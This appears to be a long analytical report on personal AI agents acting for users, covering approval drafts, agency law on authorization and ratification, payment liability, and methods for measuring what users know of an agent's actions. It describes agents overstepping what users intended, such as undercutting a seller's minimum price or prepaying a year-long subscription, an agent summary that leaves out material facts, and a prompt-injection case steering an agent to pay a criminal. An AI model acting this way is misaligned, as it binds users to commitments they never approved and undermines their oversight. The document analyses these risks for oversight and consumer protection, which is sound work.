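
### Drafts held for approval

The user learns more if the agent drafts a message and waits for approval before sending it. The user can then stop a disclosure, which a report afterward would not allow. The draft also shows the exact words, which matter because phrases such as "he might go lower" and "it's yours" can have different legal effects.

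Holding every draft for approval would bring back approval fatigue. Meta's executives told Axios they were aware of this risk, and Muse lets previously authorized, lower-risk tasks proceed.

An agent could answer buyers' routine questions on its own, but hold for the user's approval any message that accepts an offer, promises that the user will be somewhere or gives a new person the user's address. A model would have to recognize those messages, and it would miss some. The user could also limit permission to one transaction, which Muse allows, so that approving one buyer doesn't approve the next.

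Approving a message in advance is less reliable because it may no longer be true when the software sends it. Facebook Marketplace sellers can preview and edit automatic replies when they create a listing, according to PYMNTS's *Meta AI Writes Listings and Sets Prices for Facebook Marketplace Sellers*. The replies go out when buyers ask whether an item is still available. A seller could approve "I'm here" at noon, when it is accurate, and the software could send it at 9:27 p.m., when it is false.

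Waiting can also lose the sale, because a buyer who wants an answer tonight may buy from someone else. The agent could write "I'll check with Matt and get back to you" without accepting or revealing anything, but that message promises a reply that someone has to send.

### A list of open commitments

Users who let an agent send messages unread could still see a short list of what it has promised and not yet done. For Robb, early that evening, it might have contained one line:

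> Keyboard buyer coming to your address tonight between 8 and 10 p.m. You need to be there. Confirm or cancel.

This would have been easier to act on than the Marketplace thread, because it shows what will happen next and what he has to do. The list also stays short, because an entry disappears once the user keeps or cancels the commitment, whereas an action log only grows. Luo's list might have shown an active dating profile and anyone waiting for an answer.

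The list should also include deadlines set by other people. If a buyer writes that he will hold his offer open until noon, Maria needs to know before then, even though her agent has promised him nothing.

The harness can add calendar bookings and new accounts to the list automatically, but a model has to find the promises made in conversation. It may miss the ones that don't look like promises, as when the agent accepted the tenant's higher rent by writing "that works for me." A short, tidy list can then make users think they owe nobody anything else. Linking each entry to the original message would let them check the commitments on the list, but not find those the model left out.

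## Whether a user has authorized actions they never reviewed

A user who discovers an unwanted commitment may object that they never authorized it. The agent's maker, a shop or a bank can reply with this argument:

1. The user gave the agent a broad permission.
2. The action fell within the terms of that permission.
3. Whatever falls within the terms of a permission that someone gave is authorized.

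If all three claims are true, the user authorized the action without reviewing it. The argument is appealing because nobody could delegate anything if every act needed its own approval. A homeowner who asks a gardener to look after the lawn all summer has authorized him to mow it while she is away.

Suppose Maria tells her agent to keep the house stocked with coffee, and when it asks for permission to place orders at the online shop she uses, she picks "always". For three months, it buys one bag whenever she is about to run out. In the fourth month, it prepays $264 for a year of monthly deliveries because each bag costs less that way. She has seven days to cancel for a refund.

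### What the permission covers

The argument seems conclusive only if the word "terms" changes meaning partway through. The terms of a permission can mean its granted scope, which is everything it lets the agent do, or its intended scope, which is what the user meant to allow. The subscription was within the granted scope because it was an order at that shop, but not everything within that scope is authorized. Someone who lends a neighbor a house key to water the plants has made it possible for him to hold a party there without authorizing one. Everything within the intended scope is plausibly authorized, but the subscription may well fall outside it.

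Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wants it to act that way. The belief must rest on what the principal has said or done. Section 2.02, quoted on the teaching site Open Casebook, extends this authority to acts that the principal's words imply and to acts needed for the principal's goals. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs rather than the literal words. Otherwise, the instruction is read as a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood it.

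A human assistant given Maria's instruction could choose a brand and pay for shipping without asking her. He probably couldn't reasonably conclude that she wanted to commit 264 dollars for a year, especially after three months of single bags. If she had often praised him for finding bulk discounts, the answer would be less clear.

The same test gives different results for Robb's two problems with Muse. A human assistant with the same permissions might reasonably have arranged a pickup, but one who knew Robb's minimum price could not reasonably have believed that he wanted a buyer to expect a price 100 dollars below it.

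These comparisons are only analogies, because the Restatement treats agents as persons. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as a go-between. Software has no beliefs that a court could call reasonable, so the nearest substitute is what a competent human assistant would have understood from the same instructions and information.

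A court could instead treat the agent as a tool and everything it does as the user's own act. A tool can't exceed its authority, so Maria's wishes wouldn't matter. This approach suits a dispute with a shop that saw only an order from her account. It fits a dispute with the agent's maker less well, because the maker sells the agent on its ability to work out what people want from vague instructions.

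### A later, narrower instruction

Suppose Maria had written in the third month, "One bag at a time, please." Her setting would still be "always", but her permission would no longer be so broad. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, a principal can revoke an agent's authority regardless of any agreement between them, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Agents must also follow the principal's lawful instructions.

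The agent's maker might reply that Maria should have changed the setting, since software can enforce a setting exactly but has to interpret a sentence. This is sensible practical advice, but a setting for "one bag at a time" may not exist. A human assistant who understood her message could not defend the subscription by pointing to an older, broader permission.

The instruction might also have dropped out of the text the model reads, which can happen when the harness condenses a long conversation. A person who forgets an instruction has still received it, and the agent's maker has a weak case for being treated more leniently than that person, because it designed the memory that failed.

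Under section 3.09, authority also ends, even without a new instruction, when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If Maria's inbox shows that she is moving abroad in two months, a human assistant who had read it would know not to order a year of deliveries to her old address. This rule could be demanding for software agents, because an agent with access to someone's whole inbox may have more evidence of changed circumstances than most human agents do.

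### Consent without understanding

Maria might also object that she never consented to a subscription, because she didn't know that an "order" could mean a year-long commitment. Onora O'Neill's *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), a paper on medical ethics, describes consent as an attitude toward an action under a particular description, so a person can agree to one thing without agreeing to everything it involves. Maria agreed to "orders at this shop", but it doesn't follow that she agreed to "a year of coffee, paid in advance", even though that was one such order.

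One reply is that other people can only go by what someone says and does. If a private misunderstanding cancelled consent, nobody could rely on another person's consent. People also never understand everything they agree to, and O'Neill herself calls complete, fully specific consent an illusion. She concludes that consent procedures should protect people from deception and coercion, let them control how much information they receive, and let them withdraw their consent.

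By this standard, a blanket permission can be valid even if the user doesn't foresee every use of it. It is much harder to defend if its wording misleads people or if they can't withdraw it. Under section 2.02, an agent that knows what the principal meant can't rely on a broader reading. Software companies are not agents in this sense merely because they supply the product, but the same reasoning applies to them. Once a company learns that users think "Allow Always" permits less than it does, it has a weaker claim that it understood their clicks as permission for everything the setting allows.

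Agency law also requires more specific consent for some actions than for others. DeMott, a Duke University law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that a principal can give general consent to an agent's dealings without approving each deal or its terms. But consent to something that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, such as selling its own goods to the principal, must at least identify the type of transaction. Section 8.06 of the Restatement also requires the agent to act in good faith and disclose the material facts.

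Maria's click on "always" could therefore authorize an ordinary bag of coffee. It should not be enough to authorize the subscription if the agent chose it because the shop paid the agent's maker a commission. She would need to have known about the commission and agreed to purchases of that kind.

### Choosing not to look

Someone could agree with all of this and still argue that Maria accepted whatever the agent did, because she could have opened the log on any day and never did.

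Some people choose not to be told, and the law allows this. Under section 8.06, an agent seeking consent need not disclose facts if the principal has made clear that she "does not wish to know them". But Maria never said she didn't want to know. She just didn't open a record she had no particular reason to check.

The limits on what an agent may do still apply when a user explicitly asks not to hear the details. Similarly, a homeowner who tells her builder that she doesn't want to hear about the renovation hasn't given the builder permission to add a swimming pool.

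If Maria could easily have discovered the subscription in time to cancel it, her failure to look might still be a reason for her to bear part of the loss. But being responsible for part of the loss is different from having authorized the purchase. A driver who leaves a car unlocked may have to pay part of the cost of a theft but hasn't given the thief permission to take the car.

### Approval after the fact

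A principal can also approve an unauthorized act later. This is called ratification, which section 4.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement defines as the "affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then has the same effect as if the agent had been authorized from the start.

Under section 4.06, a ratification does not bind someone who did not know material facts and did not realize they were missing them. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

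DeMott adds that the approval must identify what it covers, because open-ended approval is not effective. "Thanks for everything today" would therefore not ratify a subscription. But Section 4.06 allows ratification by someone who knows she lacks the facts and accepts the act anyway. If Maria wrote, "Whatever coffee deal you signed me up for is fine," she would have identified the act and might have accepted the risk of not knowing the price.

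Accepting compensation for an unauthorized act doesn't necessarily mean approving it. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case that DeMott describes, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim without permission and stole the $25,000. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that protects lawyers' clients. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money, but the court would not conclude that without more facts. By the same reasoning, Maria could accept a small credit from the agent's maker without approving the subscription.

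#### What the agent knew

Agency law sometimes treats a principal as knowing things that only the agent knew, which lawyers call imputed knowledge. Under section 5.03, a principal is treated as having notice of a fact the agent knew, for purposes of the principal's dealings with others, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. There are exceptions, such as when the agent was acting against the principal's interests.

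The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) discusses a case about contract terms that only the agents had the chance to read. Homeowners had hired roofers, who opened packages of shingles with the terms printed on the outside. The court held the homeowners to those terms, including a clause that sent disputes to arbitration, because the roofers' authority to buy and install the shingles included authority to accept the terms of purchase.

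If a court applied the same reasoning to Maria's agent, she could not avoid the shop's seven-day limit by saying that only the agent had seen it. Imputed knowledge protects the shop from a customer who benefits from using an agent but denies knowing what the agent was told.

It would make little sense to use the same rule to show that Maria ratified the purchase. An agent nearly always knows what it has done, so if its knowledge counted as hers for this purpose, ratification would no longer require her to know anything herself.

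### The coffee subscription under three conditions

Suppose Maria did write "One bag at a time, please" before the agent bought the subscription. By analogy with a human agent, it had no actual authority to buy it. Actual authority is judged at the time of the purchase, so nothing she reads afterwards can change that. But whether she later approved the purchase depends partly on what she learned about it.

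If she never looks, she hasn't ratified the purchase. She may drink the first bag, and keeping a benefit can be evidence of consent, but she thinks it is an ordinary order and doesn't know about the other eleven bags or the advance payment. She might have ratified the purchase if she sees 264 dollars on her card statement and recognizes the shop but decides not to investigate, because she would then know that she didn't have all the facts.

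Now suppose she reads a summary that says, "I ordered your coffee, and the first bag arrives Thursday," and replies, "Great, thank you!" She approved the purchase as the summary described it, but the summary left out the facts that mattered, with no sign that anything was missing. Her reply should not count as ratification, and the company whose agent wrote the summary would have difficulty relying on it. The answer might be different if she had written to the shop to confirm the subscription and the shop had relied on her message, because courts can stop a person from denying an approval she appeared to give.

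In the third case, she receives a notice with the price, the length of the subscription and the cancellation deadline, reads it and does nothing. DeMott writes that silence alone does not express consent, even from a principal who knows all the material facts. But courts can infer consent from silence together with other conduct, such as keeping the benefits or not having objected to similar deals before. South African law is especially protective of principals because it requires ratification to be the only reasonable interpretation of what the principal did.

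If Maria lets the deadline pass and goes on drinking the coffee, it is natural to conclude that she has ratified the deal. Most legal systems would not let her keep the discount on the first bag and reject the rest. If she opened the notice only after the deadline and kept the coffee because it was already paid for, her conduct would be much weaker evidence that she ratified it. In the United States, ratifying a deal only to avoid a loss doesn't release the agent from liability.

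Her silence can also affect what the agent may do next. The Restatement treats a principal's past acceptance of similar acts as relevant to what the agent could reasonably believe. If she says nothing about this subscription, an agent that renews it next year has a better claim to authority than it had the first time.

In all three cases, the shop may still be able to hold her to the order, either through apparent authority or because the order counts as her own act. Her knowledge matters most in a dispute with the agent's maker.

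### How payment rules define "unauthorized"

Banks apply narrower tests, which often determine who loses the money. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit.

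However, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access. The CFPB's official comment gives a family member and a co-worker as examples. If such a person exceeds their authority, the customer is "fully liable" until she tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized.

Maria told the agent to buy one bag at a time. That instruction may have ended the agent's authority to buy a subscription, but it had no effect under this exception because she never told the bank.

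The customer might argue that the exception doesn't apply because software is not a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization. This does little to help her, at least when she supplied the login or card willingly, because a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the customer made it. If the software is only her tool, she made the transfer herself, and if the company behind it made the transfer, she gave that company access.

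The rule makes some sense from the bank's side. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. The customer chose the person and set the limits. But people can usually judge a relative or co-worker better than they can judge software, and may find it easier to ask a relative for the money back.

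#### Credit cards

Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, a credit card charge is authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, notes that a charge is therefore arguably authorized even if the agent that made it went beyond its actual authority.

Credit card customers can also dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. If Maria refuses the coffee, she may therefore have a claim even though the charge was authorized. Goodwin points out that the shop, not the bank, will usually bear that loss.

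If a charge is unauthorized, the law generally limits a credit card customer's loss to 50 dollars. For debit cards, *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, puts the limit at 50 dollars if the customer reports the problem within two days of discovering it and 500 dollars if they report it later but within 60 days. After that, the loss can be unlimited.

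#### The EU rule

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. That consent can cover a series of payments. In a dispute, the bank's record that someone used the customer's card or login is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorized the payment. But a customer who deliberately or through gross negligence fails to protect her login can bear the whole loss, and a bank might argue that a customer who gave her password to an agent did just that.

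The directive also has a refund rule that suits blanket permissions unusually well. A customer can get a refund for some payments initiated through a shop, even though she authorized them, if the authorization did not state the exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected given her past spending and other circumstances. She has eight weeks to ask. Maria's 264-dollar charge might qualify after three months of single-bag orders, but the shop could reply that her agent accepted the exact amount at checkout. Chargeflow, which sells tools for handling payment disputes, reported that as of November 2026 neither the EU, the UK nor the United States had a law in force written for purchases by agents.

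| | US debit cards and bank transfers | US credit cards | EU payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a payment authorized | Actual authority, or access that the customer gave | Actual, implied or apparent authority | Consent in the form agreed with the bank |
| If an agent with access oversteps | The customer bears the loss until she notifies the bank | Probably authorized | Unsettled |
| Another way to recover the money | Return the goods to the shop | Dispute goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed | Claim a refund of an unexpectedly large open-ended payment |

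#### How settled the law is

Goodwin considers it largely settled that, between US customers and their banks, a user who handed over access bears the loss. The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain, and *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as murky. For an agent that buys the wrong thing with a debit card, Goodwin's reading is the safer guide because the comment on relatives and co-workers closely fits that case.

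Authorization is more doubtful when a criminal is involved. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a customer hasn't "furnished" access if someone tricked her into giving it. They also treat a transfer as unauthorized if a hacker steals her account details from a merchant and uses them to make it. The same should apply if a hacker steals those details from the agent's maker.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. A criminal might plant text that makes Maria's agent pay him. He never had her login, and she gave the agent access willingly. She could argue that the criminal initiated the transfer, while the bank could point out that it came from an agent she had set up to make payments. Neither the definition nor the CFPB's examples clearly cover this case.

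According to the FAQs, a customer's negligence, such as writing a PIN on a debit card, can't increase her liability for an unauthorized transfer under Regulation E. Failing to check her agent's log should not increase it either. But the 60-day period for reporting an error starts when the bank sends the statement showing the transfer, whether or not she reads it, so a user who checks neither the log nor her bank statements can lose protection.

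### What banks and card issuers offered in 2026

Several US banks responded to Muse and similar agents by keeping them out of customers' accounts. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes announcements by JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup in October 2026. Chase and Citigroup still allow some read-only access, such as viewing a balance, through approved connections.

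Wells Fargo allows agents but puts the risk on the customer. Its online terms treat every transaction by a customer's agent as authorized. They took effect on November 24, the day PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported on them. Under similar Chase terms that start on January 1, 2027, customers who give an agent access authorize everything it does. In effect, both banks' contracts treat a broad permission as authorization for every later act.

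For debit cards and bank transfers, these terms can't waive a customer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act or make her liable for more than Regulation E, which implements the Act, allows. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* sets out the same limit on liability. A bank therefore couldn't use such a clause to charge Maria for a hacker's transfer, or for one made after she had told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments. The clause makes little difference in the coffee case, because Regulation E probably leaves her with the loss anyway.

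Some card issuers plan a similar approach. Executives at several banks said they would tell customers that letting an agent shop with their card is like giving the card to relatives or friends, according to *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint.

American Express has promised more. In April 2026, it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which would cover charges caused by an agent's error. The conditions in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* are fairly strict:

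- The agent must be registered with American Express.
- The agent must send the company a statement of what the customer wanted, which the customer has confirmed.
- The purchase must depart from that statement.
- The customer must first try to return the goods, if possible.

The company may also reject claims that depend on subjective wishes, such as a request for the "best" product. If Maria had confirmed a limit of one bag per order, the subscription would clearly have violated it. If she had confirmed only "keep us stocked with coffee", American Express could say the agent had done so. The protection is therefore more useful to customers who spelled out their limits beforehand than to those who gave the vague instructions that make agents convenient.

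*American Express's ACE Developer Kit* (Mușat, 2026) reports that American Express would treat a charge resulting from a hijacked agent as fraud, not agent error, and handle it under a different process. Mușat also reports that the company does not see the program as changing the underlying rules on liability.

The protection was also probably not yet usable by late 2026. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November that American Express was the only card provider offering it, but the company's page described it as for "the future", with full terms still to come. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026) reported in October that no agent was yet using the system that would record customers' instructions.

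If neither the bank nor the card issuer pays, Maria can seek a refund from the agent's maker. Goodwin sees who pays when an agent exceeds what its user allowed as the main unresolved question, because existing payment rules do not settle it. Visa requires companies that offer purchases by agents to verify users' instructions and keep records. Following such rules may protect a company from card network penalties, but it doesn't prevent a customer from suing.

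Few customers are likely to sue over 264 dollars. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many people could pursue small claims against the makers of agents, since legal fees may exceed the loss and many online services' terms prevent customers from suing as a group. In Kiplinger, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, recommends giving the agent a separate bank account with a limited balance, which caps the loss even if the user never finds out what the agent bought.

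## How to measure what a user knows about an agent's activity

Whether a user has ratified an agent's action depends on what the user knew about it. A company that says its agent keeps users informed is also making a claim about what users know. The direct way to test such claims is to ask users what the agent has done and compare their answers with what it did. But approval rates, satisfaction, trust and task success are easier to measure, and people often treat them as substitutes.

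### Why the usual measures fall short

An approval rate doesn't show whether the user read the requests, since someone who studies every request can have the same rate as someone who reads none. A satisfaction rating depends on what the user has found out so far. Robb had no reason to complain at nine o'clock on the evening of the keyboard sale, because he didn't know that a buyer was coming. A trust rating measures only what the user expects of the agent.

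Task success is limited evidence of what a user knows, even though people who know what is going on should do better work. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, rejects performance as a substitute for measuring awareness because other factors also affect performance. The association is probably weaker still when an agent does the work. For example, Maria's agent could book an excellent hotel without her knowing anything about it.

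### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, September 2025) shows how far outcomes and users' knowledge can diverge. The researchers built 16 mock websites, each with one design meant to push or trick visitors into a choice they wouldn't otherwise make. One site slipped an extra product into the shopping cart, and another had a pre-checked box consenting to personalized advertising.

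Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, on the other eight. They supervised by watching a recording of Operator at work. They could pause it, show approval by letting it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed. The researchers recorded whether each participant avoided the manipulation, then asked whether they had seen one.

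Tang and colleagues report that supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks. But in their table, avoidance was higher with supervision in only ten tasks, equal at 100 percent in four, and lower in two. Some of the gains were large. With the pre-checked box, for example, avoidance rose from 33 to 80 percent.

By contrast, participants were less aware of manipulation when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone. Every site contained a manipulation, but participants incorrectly answered that they had seen none 66 percent of the time when supervising and 59 percent of the time when working alone.

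People could avoid a manipulation without noticing it because they often stopped a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Some of the success was also due to Operator itself, which avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations when the researchers tested it without supervision and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Among the reasons for success under supervision, the researchers list 17 instances in which the participant hadn't noticed the manipulation because of the pace or the limited view. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

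Supervision improved outcomes on most tasks, but that does not mean the supervisors knew more about what they had avoided.

The evidence that awareness fell is weaker than the evidence that avoidance improved. If everyone answered after every task, the difference is about 12 answers, with 176 answers in each condition, which could be due to chance. The result also depends on a single yes-or-no question. A suspicious participant who always said yes would have got a perfect score, because the study included no honest websites. After answering the question once, participants also knew what to look for on the next site.

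### SAGAT, SPAM and SART

Human factors researchers have been measuring awareness for decades, mostly in pilots, drivers and medical staff. Moens and colleagues found 38 instruments. The three best known differ in when they question people and whether anyone checks the answers. Applied to Maria while her agent is selling her bicycle, they might work like this:

| Instrument | What Maria would be asked | What it records |
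|---|---|---|
| Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) | With the app hidden: "What has your agent promised the buyer?" | Whether her answer is right |
| Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) | The same question, with the app open | Whether her answer is right and how long it takes |
| Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) | Afterward: "How well did you understand the situation?" | Her own rating |

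In SAGAT, researchers freeze a task at unpredictable moments and ask the participant about all three levels of situation awareness. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) describes an experiment with people working alongside a robot. The researchers blanked the participant's headset display, paused the robot, and then asked three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings.

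SAGAT has the strongest evidence behind it. It detected a difference in awareness between conditions in 85.5 percent of the 152 studies where researchers expected one, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. Moens and colleagues caution that the evidence may not be fully independent, although it draws on more than 200 studies by many researchers.

The method's main practical weakness is that the work has to stop, which is often impossible outside a simulator. Experts also have to write new questions for each task, and if they choose poorly, the result can be a precise score for knowledge that doesn't matter.

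In SPAM, people answer questions one at a time while the work continues. The displays stay visible, so people can score well by knowing where to find an answer as well as by remembering it. But SPAM detected expected differences only 64 percent of the time. People can postpone a question until they are less busy, so the test may miss the moments when they know least. SPAM worsened performance or increased workload in 6 of 15 studies. None of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for these effects found any.

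SART is much easier to run because people rate themselves after the task, for example on how demanding it was and how well they understood it. Most studies have found no significant correlation between these ratings and scores on tests with right answers. In one study, people's SART scores rose with their confidence but fell as their accuracy increased. Ratings also depend on how the task turned out, which is a serious problem for measuring knowledge of an agent's activity, because a user whose errand succeeded may conclude that they followed the agent's work well.

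### Studies of people overseeing agents

Recent research on agents mostly measures something close to users' knowledge of agent activity. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that code could pass these checks and still be wrong.

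Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 usable attempts at the tasks with hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had found similar misplaced confidence among people checking an agent's record with a redesigned display.

Counting the checks people made would also have been misleading. Participants made at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71 attempts, but only 35 attempts produced evidence that could expose the defect. In five of those 35, participants had the evidence but did not understand it. People who fixed the defect spent more of their time not typing (62 percent, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish the two groups.

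Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were more useful. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. A person's ratings can therefore be informative when compared with each other, but not with someone else's.

This experiment tested whether people could find faults in an agent's work, not whether they knew what the agent had done. *AgentGUI*, the small study of a redesigned display, came closer by asking 14 or 15 questions about each agent run. But participants could look up the answers, so their scores show how well the display helped them find information, not what they already knew. The Texas Tech study of work reports measured the reports rather than users' knowledge, by testing how much of a log someone could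 recover from a report.

It is hard to find a study that asks ordinary users, without warning and without the record in front of them, what their personal agent has done.

### A test for an agent that works for days

SAGAT would need some changes for this purpose. Its guidelines call for freezes three to six minutes apart, but a personal agent may work for a week while its user pays attention for only a few minutes. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military training exercise with a slower schedule, in which SAGAT questions popped up on staff members' screens twice a day. An agent's user could get the questions through phone notifications, preferably at unpredictable times. The agent wouldn't have to stop, because the researcher could save a copy of the log when the questions go out and mark the answers against it.

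The questions should cover the permissions the agent holds, the actions it has taken, its open commitments, and the steps that can't be undone. The researcher should pick facts that matter to the user, because a random sample of log entries would mostly test whether users remember searches and file reads. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* says that SAGAT questions should be clear and have answers that are easy to mark right or wrong. The researcher should therefore ask "Did your agent accept an offer for the bicycle?" rather than "Is your agent handling the sale well?"

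The log doesn't contain every answer, so a person should also check sources such as the hotel's booking terms and the chat with the buyer. If the agent wrote the test, it could leave out the same facts it left out of its report.

The test also needs false statements. *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)* (McGuinness, 2004) describes a suitable format, developed at the defense company BAE Systems. Military personnel marked statements such as "A column of enemy tanks is now leaving the city" true or false and rated their confidence in each answer. Marking a true statement as true is a hit, and marking a false one as true is a false alarm. For an agent, plausible false statements could describe steps it planned but never carried out.

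*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)* (Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that separates how much people know, how much they think they know, and how readily they accept statements as true. Researchers have used it with firefighters and drivers, among others.

#### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose Maria's agent has worked for a week, and she receives 24 statements about what it did, half of them true. She marks each one true or false and gives her confidence, from 50 percent for a guess to 100 percent for certainty.

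| Topic | A true statement | A false statement | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions held | It can message any seller without asking you | It can see your bank balance | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Actions taken | It moved your dentist appointment | It canceled your gym membership | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Commitments open | A buyer is coming for the bicycle on Saturday | You owe a seller a reply by Friday | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
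| Steps that can't be undone | Your hotel booking allows no refund | It permanently deleted last year's photos | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | | | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Maria's hit rate is 7/12, or 58 percent, and her false-alarm rate is 2/12, or 17 percent. She rejected the other ten false statements, so she got 17 of 24 right, or 71 percent. If her average confidence was 85 percent, she was overconfident by 85 − 71 = 14 percentage points.

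Now suppose another user, Ben, takes a similar test about his own agent and accepts nearly everything, with 11 hits and 9 false alarms. On the true statements alone, he would seem much better informed than Maria, at 92 percent to her 58. The false statements reverse that:

knowledge score = hit rate − false-alarm rate

Maria scores about 42 points (58 − 17, calculated from the unrounded rates), and Ben scores 17 (92 − 75). Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics behind McGuinness's method, has a more refined measure called d′ ("d-prime"). It converts each rate to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve, before subtracting. Maria's d′ is 1.18 and Ben's is 0.71. The measure assumes that impressions of true and false statements follow bell curves with the same spread. Edgar and colleagues doubt that the spreads are usually equal and generally use measures that don't require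 this assumption.

The total also doesn't show what Maria most needs to learn. She recognized all three actions, but only one of three permissions and one of three steps that can't be undone. Three statements per topic are too few to judge one person, so a researcher would combine the answers of many users and report each topic separately. The confidence ratings also show which mistakes users were confident about.

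A user doesn't need to remember everything, so after Maria gives her first answers, the researcher could let her open the app and time how long she takes to find the facts she missed, as SPAM does. If she finds the refund terms in ten seconds, the record is easy to use, but she still didn't know about them before she looked.

### How questions change what users know

Asking people about an agent makes them pay attention to it, which is the main difficulty in measuring what they know. Critics of SAGAT, a technique that freezes a simulation to ask participants about it, have raised a similar concern that the questions act as cues and change what people recall or consider important. Moens and colleagues conclude that the freezes don't seem to harm performance or workload, but that more research is needed on whether they alter awareness.

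Asking people what they know can change what they know, and this problem is probably worse with personal agents than in flight simulators. A pilot in a simulator is already watching the instruments, while a user may not have thought about her agent for days. If she is asked whether it has accepted an offer, she learns from the question that it might have. She may then read the log that evening, so a second test would partly measure the effect of the first.

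The coding experiment gives some idea of how large such an effect could be. Halfway through, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. They had fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before that and fixed 18 of 35 afterward. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but either way, the later results came from people who had changed during the study.

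The extra attention may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. If quizzes work the same way, spacing them out might let users return to their normal habits. But the lower figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

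A safer design would test each person once. Participants could agree at the start to one unannounced quiz within the next three months, and the researcher could compare people tested in different weeks. This design needs many more participants and can't show how one person's knowledge changes. Agreeing to a quiz may also make people more watchful, so the study should include a second group who agree only to let the researcher see how often they open their logs, and who don't expect a quiz. If the group expecting a quiz opens its logs more often, the quiz results probably overstate what ordinary users know.

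The false statements might also lead Maria to remember later that her gym membership was canceled when it wasn't. The researcher should therefore give her the correct answers as soon as she finishes. She may also need them to act on something the test revealed, such as a refund deadline that night.

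## Which designs keep users informed

A personal agent may take hundreds of actions in a day, and its user may have only a few minutes to review them. To keep the user informed, the system has to select which actions to bring to the user's attention, and when.

### What should interrupt the user

Software can interrupt the user with a permission prompt or a notification. It can also leave updates in the action log or save them for a digest, a summary that arrives at a set time, such as every evening.

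When and how an agent should inform the user depends mainly on whether the user can still change the outcome and how soon that chance ends. If Maria's agent is about to book a nonrefundable room, it should ask her before paying, because she can't undo the booking afterward. If she can cancel the room free of charge until Friday, a line in tonight's digest is soon enough. If a courier has moved a delivery to this afternoon and she has to sign for it, the agent should tell her immediately. If the agent has archived sixty newsletters, an entry in the log is enough.

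Price is a poor guide to which actions an agent should report right away. Maria needs to hear immediately about a 15-dollar keyboard sale that will bring a stranger to the door, but the purchase of an expensive coat can wait for the digest if she can return it within a month.

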